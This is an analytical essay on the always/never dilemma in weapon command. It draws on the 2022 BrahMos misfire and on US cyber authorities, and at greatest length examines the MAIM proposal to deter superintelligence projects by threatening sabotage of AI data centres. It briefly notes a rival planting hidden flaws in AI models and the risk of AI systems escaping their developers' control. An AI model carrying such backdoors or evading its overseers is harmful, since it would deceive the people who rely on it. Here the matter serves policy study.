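The threshold for acting on a warning also depends only on the ratio of the two losses, not their size. When C_fp was 100 and C_fn was 50, a leader had to be 67% sure before acting. If both losses are a thousand times smaller, the threshold is still 67%.

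Higher stakes make the remaining risk harder to accept. Suppose a new safeguard costs 1 on the same scale and removes a 10% chance of acting wrongly. If C_fp is 100, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 10 and is well worth buying. If C_fp is 0.1, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.01, so a sensible government would skip it and accept a weapon that is less safe than it could be.

Feaver and Geers have a reasonable defence. "Always" and "never" are extreme demands, and governments don't make them of rifles. Armies accept that some rifles will jam and some soldiers will fire by mistake. If the dilemma exists only where both kinds of failure are intolerable, most weapons don't pose it.

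But a failure can be intolerable without threatening a society's existence. One accidental nuclear explosion in an empty desert would not destroy the United States. Feaver considered it dangerous because it could lead to escalation, which other weapons can cause too. The chapter mentions Nitro Zeus, a reported American plan for a cyber attack that would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. Pilots flying into Iran would have needed the attack to work, and launching it by mistake in peacetime could have started a war. The claim that only existential stakes create the dilemma is therefore too strong, though the chapter's more cautious wording remains defensible.

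### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country, and killed nobody, according to Businessworld's *Commanding Officer, Others To Blame For Accidentally Firing BrahMos Missile Into Pakistan*. Pakistan did not fire back, as Kimball notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

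India said nothing publicly for two days. Its defence ministry then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). But a court of inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, Kadidal (2022) reports for Janes. The Air Force dismissed them in August.

The Air Force gave the details in March 2024, when it answered a case in the Delhi High Court. The inquiry had heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. The inquiry found that the missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box. The commander of a road convoy had failed to make sure that crews disconnected every missile on the launcher before it moved, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental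 BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. Inspectors were auditing the exercise at the time.

Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the dismissed officers, told the court that he could not have prevented the launch. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, quotes his claim that two other officers overrode pop-up safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Sharma was fighting his dismissal and had reason to blame others, but his account is compatible with the inquiry's, because the attached connectors could have made a launch possible and someone could then have dismissed the warnings. If so, the launcher's own crew defeated two safeguards.

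The Indian government told the court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The government was defending the dismissals and so had a motive to stress the danger. Still, a Pakistani officer watching the missile approach could not have known that it was unarmed or that nobody had meant to fire it.

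The accident was a clear failure of the never requirement with a conventional weapon, but it is weaker evidence that the two demands conflicted. Connected missiles are presumably quicker to fire, but India did not need to fire any that day, and disconnecting them would have taken the crew only a little time. Feaver and Geers could also reply that the episode was frightening mainly because both countries have nuclear weapons. They are probably right, which means the severity of a mistake depends on where a missile lands as well as what it carries.

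### Who can order an American cyber attack?

In August 2018, a year after the chapter appeared, President Donald Trump's administration gave the military advance authority for offensive cyber operations by adopting National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The policy was classified, and Congress waited more than 17 months to see it. The Pentagon's general counsel said that it allowed "the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense" for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* explains that the military could begin an operation without White House approval.

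Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority for emergencies, whereas NSPM-13 lets the military carry out cyber operations while the president is alive and in contact, because White House approval is slow and a mistake would usually do limited harm. NSPM-13 delegates more than Feaver and Geers advised, though they had expected delegation to expand. Nuclear pre-delegation had spread beyond defence, and they thought such a spread "even more likely" with less destructive weapons.

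Joe Biden's administration began reviewing the policy. In 2022 Representative Mike Gallagher urged it not to pull back the delegation, arguing that quick offensive operations helped deter Russia, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. Katie Sutton, Trump's 2025 nominee to head cyber policy at the Pentagon, promised to re-evaluate the rules to keep pace with changing technology, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*.

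Officials in 2026 have favoured more freedom to act. In April, Katherine Sutton told a House committee that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient" (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026). General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command, told the Senate in written answers before his confirmation that commanders should be able to use cyber weapons "at the lowest possible level", though with strategic oversight (*Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*). But in the same answers he wrote that if an enemy launched a destructive attack on the United States, his forces would retaliate "when directed by the President". In June, he added that a new national strategy "affords additional operational latitude" (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026), but that phrase does not specify who may now approve which operations.

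The rules for a newer programme are public. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum Trump signed in August 2026, lets the government use private companies for cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Two officials, one from the Department of Justice and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation, consult each other and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has gone beyond its instructions, for instance by hitting an American's computer, must stop and report this immediately.

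The limits are stricter where a mistake would probably do more harm, as one would expect if higher stakes make the dilemma more severe. The rules on attribution are less cautious. Officials are to assume that a foreign group does not belong to a government unless clear intelligence shows that it does. This makes it easier to act in time, but if the assumption is wrong, an American company will have attacked another state's hackers on Washington's behalf. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and attribution. As of 9 September, the Justice Department was still working through the rules, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*.

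### Five conditions

The cases of nuclear weapons, the BrahMos and cyber operations suggest five conditions that make the dilemma acute. This list is the reference's own, not Feaver and Geers's.

The dilemma requires that failing to act and acting wrongly would both do great harm. If only one would, a government can guard against that one and relax the other demand. The next two conditions are that leaders have little time to decide and that the force or its command is open to attack, since both push a leader to act on weaker evidence. The last condition is that the weapon is meant to deter and must be visibly ready to do so. A government can make a weapon very safe by locking it away in pieces, but a rival who knows this may doubt that it could be used in time.

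The table applies the conditions to four cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear missiles in silos | BrahMos during the 2022 exercise | Blocking malicious traffic | Hidden access to a rival's power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to act is very costly | Yes | No | Sometimes | In a war |
| Acting wrongly is very costly | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Little time | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
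| Force or command open to attack | Yes | Not that day | Yes | Yes, if the rival finds the access |
| Deterrence needs visible readiness | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |

Blocking traffic can meet three of the conditions and still pose hardly any dilemma, because mistakes do little harm and a government can tolerate computers making them. The power grid is the hardest non-nuclear case. Sutton accuses China of placing disruptive capabilities inside American infrastructure to prepare for a possible conflict, and Rudd thinks China's aim is partly to deter the United States in a crisis. Whoever holds such access wants it to work when a war starts, perhaps years after the break-in, and wants nobody to use it before then. Discovery could also be dangerous. Feaver and Geers think the victim of an intrusion at a sensitive military site has to treat it as a possible prelude to attack.

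Showing readiness is awkward with a cyber weapon, because a government that proves it has access also shows its rival where to look. American officials have not settled how much to rely on such threats. Sutton speaks of "signaling our resolve", but when Senator Angus King asked Rudd in January whether his agencies should develop an offensive cyber deterrence policy, Rudd did not answer directly, according to Nextgov's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026).

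## Could a threat to strike AI infrastructure be kept ready and credible?

Hidden access to a rival's computers is also part of a plan to deter development of the most powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale.

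The great powers, chiefly the United States and China, would threaten each other. Each has reason to fear that the other will build a superintelligence, because a rival that kept control of it might develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, and one that lost control could endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. The first country to do this might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

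Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, which includes stealing a model or secretly degrading its training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets. The final step is broader hostilities, such as a large-scale attack on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want rivals to discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider war.

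### Acting before the danger arrives

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but a state carrying out a MAIM threat would strike before its rival had built the AI system it feared, whereas nuclear retaliation follows the attack it is meant to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because a saboteur does not have to survive a first strike and the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

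Striking first makes one part of the always requirement easier, because the force does not have to work after a nuclear attack. But it means the state cannot wait for proof. A country whose missiles are safe in submarines can wait until warheads have exploded, so it does not have to rely on sensors to tell it whether it is under attack. A state that waited until its rival had a superintelligence might find that sabotage no longer worked, so it would have to act beforehand on a forecast, even if its spies knew exactly what the rival's project was doing that day.

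Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government may have little reason to give up its AI programme voluntarily, because it would lose much the same thing as it would in a successful attack.

In an invented example, a government values success at 100, would lose an investment of 10 if sabotage succeeded, and gets 0 if it stops now. If m is the probability that sabotage succeeds, continuing is worth 100(1 − m) − 10m. Continuing is better than stopping unless m exceeds about 91%, so the threat has to be very reliable. If an attack would also lead to a war in which the government lost another 200, the threshold would fall to about 32%, though the attacker would suffer in that war too.

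Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a rival that continued its project. It could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and make it divert money from research to protection. This is a reasonable answer, but these are more modest goals than stopping the project.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

The main argument that such a threat could be kept ready and credible is that the targets are so large. The most advanced AI needs huge buildings full of specialised chips, which no country can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building such a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one. It could also raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the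 supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less confident. Companies can rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. Writing alone, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets a fairly low bar for success, which is that sabotage delays the rival's AI development by at least six months. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

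The length of the delay depends partly on how fast the victim is building. Suppose a country's computing capacity doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves planned construction untouched. The country regains its old capacity in about 11 months. It reaches twice that capacity about six months late, and four times that capacity only three and a half months late, because by then the new data centres have far more capacity than the ones it lost.

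This example assumes that someone keeps paying for buildings a rival has just shown it can destroy. Private investors might refuse, though a frightened government could pay instead. The sums are already large. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. It also quotes the head of an Amazon partner company on how scarce computing capacity is. A project that lost its main site might therefore find few idle chips to rent.

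A government could solve that problem by taking chips from other users. Suppose the leading AI company has 30% of the country's computing capacity, and an attack destroys half of everyone's. If the government then gives the company 90% of what is left, the company has 45% of the original total, up from 30% before the attack.

To keep the victim from rebuilding, the attacker would have to keep hitting new sites or attack the factories that make the chips. Much of that production is in Taiwan, so attacking the factories would bring in a third party and might cut off the attacker's own supply of chips. Even then, the victim's researchers would keep their knowledge, and copies of their models might survive elsewhere. Physical attacks therefore look better suited to delaying a project than to ending it. A delay could still be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate.

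Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American AI models, or merely claim to have done so. The American military might then be afraid to rely on them. This damage would be harder to repair than a building, because new data centres would not restore trust in the models. A mere claim, however, would work only if the Americans could not check it.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

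Iran attacked data centres in March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began bombing the country. On 1 March Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon soon confirmed that drones had hit two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

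The attacks disrupted about 60 of the company's services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the things that stopped working. The disruption appears to have stayed local, unlike earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

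AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This separation keeps a fire or power cut in one zone from affecting the others, but it did not prevent Iran from hitting two of the three zones in the UAE during a war.

Recovery was slow. On 30 April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted and Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two UAE sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers affected in the UAE had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups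 or data they could still copy. AWS gave no date for restoring its services, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

The March drones may not have caused all the lasting damage, because Iran attacked the Bahrain site again. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the site's central infrastructure with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) notes that Amazon did not confirm this on its status page. But InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the company later acknowledged damage in several Bahrain zones, more than it had designed its services to withstand. If the July attack did much of that damage, an attacker who wants to keep a data centre closed may have to strike it more than once.

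The Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain facility because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work, and the Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Nobody outside the military and Amazon seems to know whether the attacks affected that work.

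The attacks are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable in wartime, but they did not test MAIM. Iran was not demanding that anyone stop developing AI. It was already at war, so its leaders did not have to decide whether hitting a data centre was worth starting a war. The data centres were also in the Gulf, and a Chinese missile attack on one in Virginia during peacetime would be far more dangerous.

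### How long would the option last?

Targets can change after an attack, or even after a threat. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites six people who said that by September the country was quietly revising the plan because of the war. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus.

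The plan changed within six months, though building the new sites will take much longer. If other countries do the same, an attacker will need more weapons and better intelligence to cause the same delay. An attacker who would probably destroy any given site might still fail to destroy them all, as with a small nuclear arsenal.

Hidden access to a computer network can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A company may update its software, replace its equipment or dismiss an employee who was secretly helping a foreign government. If an intruder has a 5% chance of losing access each month, the chance of still having it is 54% after one year and 29% after two. With three independent ways in, each with the same monthly risk, the chance that at least one survives for two years is about 65%. But if the company rebuilds its whole network, the intruder may lose all three at once.

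The attacker also cannot easily check whether the option still works. American missile crews rehearse launches every month, and the Air Force counts the failures, but an intruder who tests hidden access too thoroughly risks exposing it. The attacker would therefore have to guess the nearest equivalent to r, the probability that the weapon works when ordered, and that guess would become less reliable over time.

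A successful attack would often use up the option too, because the victim would look for the weakness, repair it and search for others. Covert sabotage might avoid this for a while, since the victim might blame an ordinary technical fault. But a government that does not know it was attacked would not take the damage as a warning to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep AI data centres vulnerable to attack. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. States might similarly agree not to put their largest data centres in fortified sites.

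This is hard to reconcile with another of their aims, stopping terrorists from stealing dangerous AI models. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would make rivals' cyberattacks less effective and physical attacks more likely. A company could in principle protect its models from theft while leaving its data centres open to disruption, but many of the same measures, such as screening employees and monitoring networks, would make both theft and disruption harder.

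Governments may also prefer to protect their AI projects rather than leave them vulnerable to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States fortifies its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. A country that thought it was winning would find the strategy tempting.

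### Would leaders risk a war?

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation could deter a saboteur. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would also break a strong norm, since governments regard training an AI model as legitimate business and would see the strike as an outrage. And Chinese leaders would need to be very confident that the American project was about to become decisive.

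Doubts about whether sabotage would work further weaken the threat's credibility. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would do a state 100 units of harm, and retaliation for an attack would do it 20, whether or not the attack succeeded. Let p be the probability that the rival will succeed if left alone, and s the probability that an attack stops it. Attacking is worthwhile when p × s × 100 > 20. If s is 90%, p has to exceed only 22%. If s is 30%, p has to exceed 67%, and if s is below 20%, attacking is never worthwhile. The rival can make the same calculation, so if it thinks sabotage is unlikely to work, it will also think the threat is a bluff.

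Delaney has quantified his doubts, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is threatening sabotage. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If China did that, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this would happen.

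These are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points would make the product 39%, and lowering each by ten would make it 15%. Delaney treats the three as largely independent, but he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. He thinks an attack on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Iran's behaviour fits that view, since it attacked Amazon only after the war had begun.

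Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these doubts underestimate governments. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology, and they do not need to believe in superintelligence to start work. Norms can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Once officials understand the danger, they may come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence.

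The point about cyber commands is correct, but it applies only to the ability to attack, not the authority to do so. Officers can prepare an attack for years without their president ever being willing to order it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. They observe that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid with such an attack. But if that threat protects the grid, it might also protect American data centres from the saboteurs on whom MAIM relies.

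The reply is more convincing for the lower steps of the ladder. States already spy on one another and break into one another's networks, so a government could begin with familiar actions and raise the pressure gradually. But the actions leaders would most readily order are also the least likely to stop a determined rival. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Step | Would leaders order it? | Would it stop a determined project? |
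|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Yes, states already do it | No |
| Covert sabotage | Plausibly | It might cause a delay, if the access still works |
| Open cyberattack | Perhaps, despite the risk of retaliation | It might cause a delay, until the victim repairs the damage |
| Physical attack | Probably only in a war or an extreme crisis | It would probably cause a longer delay, especially if repeated |
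| Broader hostilities | Only as a last resort | Possibly, but with a risk of nuclear war |

### How much time would there be?

A president who receives warning of a nuclear attack has minutes to decide. A government watching a rival's AI project would probably have longer, but it would not know how long. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion could happen within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

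Those projections describe something nobody had yet observed. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a simpler illustration of the speed, in which AI makes research ten times as fast overall and a decade of progress takes one year. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If American research then ran ten times as fast for six months while Chinese research continued at its old pace, the gap would grow from six months of progress to five years.

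A state that wanted to intervene would use up much of its time before attacking. Suppose a recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence. Spies might need three months to recognise it, and leaders another two to accept the finding. If warnings and milder sabotage took four more, three months would remain for a serious attack. If the recursion took only three months, the spies would recognise it just as it produced superintelligence.

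Just gaining access to the rival's networks could take months or years, so a state would have to start long before it knew whether it would need the option. It would also find it hard to tell when a recursion had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as fully autonomous research, as distinct from the AI-assisted research that companies were already doing in 2025. But a company can hand its research to AI one task at a time. A state that waited until people had stopped contributing might act after most of the acceleration had happened, but if it acted earlier it would have weaker evidence.

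Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may come too close to superintelligence to serve as the limit. If so, they want inspections and other forms of transparency to help states enforce earlier limits with a wider safety margin.

Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. A faster one could take China by surprise. A slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead, in which case China would have no need to attack.

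The option may also weaken as the project advances. Once an AI model is finished, its owner can copy its files to other sites, so destroying the data centre that trained it would no longer eliminate it. A more capable model might also help its owner find intruders and shut them out. A state that waited for better evidence could therefore lose the ability to act.

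## Would restraint weaken the threat, as it does with nuclear weapons?

A government that strikes early, before its ability to do so declines, knows less about what it is striking. It could fail the never requirement in two ways. An operator with hidden access to a rival's data centre might use it without permission, as a rogue officer might fire a missile. The more likely failure is that a president with full authority orders an attack on a project that posed no threat.

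Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the historical evidence is strong that wars do not start by accident. He writes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. He thinks whether a government attacks a rival's AI project will depend more on what the government's leaders believe about the project than on how advanced it is.

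The narrow definition of the never requirement covers only accidents and unauthorised use, so it excludes a mistaken but lawful strike. Davis's wider definition includes such strikes, and it covers most of the concerns about AI infrastructure. Codes would not prevent these strikes, just as they would not have stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

No published work seems to apply the always/never dilemma to strikes on AI infrastructure, so the comparison here is the reference's own.

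### What can a rival see?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how a state could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American spies might find that China is stockpiling advanced chips, leading Washington to conclude that China is about to surge ahead when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service (a false positive). They might also overlook a powerful new model design (a false negative).

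Chips, data centres and computing capacity are the easiest to watch from outside, but Arnold doubts they are a reliable guide. Better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

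The work also goes on in many places, including at least a dozen American laboratories. Both governments have reason to understate their progress, since a project that seems to be behind is less likely to be attacked. Spying to judge a rival's progress can itself raise tensions, because the same access lets a spy steal the rival's secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress.

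Officials can misread who is behind a project as well as what it can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how the Chinese military saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. Chinese officials could therefore mistake an American company's commercial product for a US government bid for dominance.

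Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would lash out without MAIM too, perhaps sooner. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM would at least add talks, agreed steps for escalation and ways to verify what each side was doing.

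Hendrycks and Khoja are right that dropping MAIM would not make anyone less afraid. But a government that already has access to a rival's network can act on a false report in hours, while one that has prepared nothing would need months and might discover the error in that time. The talks and verification would reduce errors whether or not anyone threatened sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not rush to accept inspections without pressure.

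They also argue, less convincingly, that if a country protects its project heavily and refuses to negotiate despite milder sabotage, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a government that only wanted to keep out thieves and saboteurs might do the same, especially after someone had sabotaged its project.

### Where is the line?

Even with perfect information, officials would have to decide what justified an attack, because AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the established nuclear powers tolerate each other's weapons and would retaliate only against a launch.

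David Abecassis examines the problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. He wants a red line that a rival must cross to do what is forbidden, and that others can monitor and explain clearly. He doubts that fully automated AI research, the line Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, meets these requirements, because a rival could approach it in steps so small that none would seem to justify an attack.

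Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible has other problems. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so it is hard to draw a line around one without including the other. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a finished model can improve a great deal with better tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance.

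Delaney adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the important factor is the gap between the two countries. If so, the same project could be harmless to a rival one month behind but alarming to one three years behind. Each government would then need to know how far behind the other believed itself to be.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research would clearly warrant disruption. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines, because the law often uses deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still restrains people. Tax law, which tries to be exact, is in their view particularly fragile. Governments could start with a loose line and make it more precise through talks. If talks failed, an early, limited act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

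The legal comparison overlooks that people learn what "reasonable" means from judges applying it to one case after another, and nobody would do this for Washington and Beijing. Loose lines may well make a rival cautious, but they do not help an official decide whether a particular project has crossed one. Mueller notes that an exact line makes a threat more believable but also lets the rival see how close it can safely go. A government choosing between the two therefore faces a version of the dilemma, because a loose line discourages more of the dangerous projects but makes a mistaken attack more likely.

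### How much would a second source help?

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the projects that worry a government are dangerous. An indicator, such as a pattern in a data centre's power use, flags 90% of the dangerous projects but also 10% of the harmless ones. Of 2,000 projects, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are harmless. The indicator flags 90 dangerous projects and 190 harmless ones, so a flagged project has only about a 32% chance of being dangerous.

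Now add a second indicator that is just as good and makes its errors independently.

| Rule for flagging a project (illustrative) | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Either of two indicators | 99% | 19% | 22% |
| Both indicators | 81% | 1% | 81% |

If the government waits for both, it misses nine additional dangerous projects but avoids attacking 171 harmless ones. Under the threshold formula for acting on a warning, waiting is the better policy unless missing a dangerous project is more than 19 times as bad as attacking a harmless one.

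Even if a rival's superintelligence would end the country's independence, the formula includes only the harm that an attack would have prevented, which is small if sabotage would probably fail. A mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country could also threaten the attacker's survival.

Independence between indicators matters as much here as it does for nuclear warning. A large cloud service needs both chips and electricity, so it could trigger an indicator for each. If half of each indicator's false alarms come from causes that trigger both, the two together flag about 100 harmless projects, compared with 19 if the false alarms were independent. The chance that a flagged project is dangerous then falls from 81% to about 45%. Agreement between two agencies that rely on the same spy would be even weaker evidence.

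Waiting for a second indicator need not weaken the threat, even though it makes a dangerous project more likely to escape attack. A rival deciding whether to start such a project will compare its chance of being attacked if it does with its chance if it doesn't. Suppose the government attacks every project it flags, and the rival knows this. If the government requires one indicator, the rival's chance of being attacked is 90% if it starts a dangerous project and 10% if it doesn't. If the government requires both, the chances are 81% and 1%. The difference is 80 percentage points in both cases, so the rival has as much reason to hold back, and the government attacks a tenth as many harmless projects.

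Waiting for confirmation need not weaken the threat, because a threat gives a rival a reason to obey only if obeying makes it safer. What matters is how much more likely the threat is to be carried out if the rival disobeys than if it obeys. If an indicator has a chance r of flagging a dangerous project and a chance q of flagging a harmless one, requiring two independent indicators instead of one changes this difference from r − q to r² − q². The new difference equals (r − q)(r + q), so it is the same as the old one when r and q add up to one, as they do here. If each indicator caught only 60% of dangerous projects, still with 10% false alarms, the difference would shrink from 50 points to 35. Spies watching a secret project may well do no better than that, in which case waiting for confirmation would weaken the threat.

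### Is the threat coercion or self-defence?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object to the threat itself, calling it "unilateral and coercive" in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their warning that the threat could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nobody could tell when a rival's project had reached the critical moment, so each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia.

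Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He thinks the Cold War stayed cold because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to do so. Arnold describes how such a balance might collapse: a government attacks first because it fears that its rival suspects it of being close to superintelligence and will therefore attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the RAND researchers have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They say that the country seeking total dominance is the one behaving coercively, and that a threat to sabotage its project is an effort to keep some balance of power. They consider the threat proportionate when the project's success would let a rival escape nuclear deterrence.

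The strength of this reply depends on what the attacker knows. Mueller distinguishes a preemptive attack, which comes just before an enemy's own attack and may be legal, from a preventive one, which removes a danger that might develop later and usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption, but in Mueller's terms most of it would be prevention, because a country training an AI model may have no plan to attack anyone. The claim of self-defence weakens as the evidence of a hostile plan becomes more doubtful and mistakes become more likely. Even a justified attack could escalate, because a victim that knew its project was harmless would see the attack as unprovoked, whatever the attacker had sincerely believed.

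The capabilities of a superintelligent rival are also disputed. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same collection, argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming first strike reliable against a country that had deployed its nuclear forces well. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random or deliver bombs by other means. If Fearon is right, a government that correctly identified a rival's superintelligence project could still be wrong to go to war over it for fear of conquest. His argument does not address the fear that the rival might lose control of the system.

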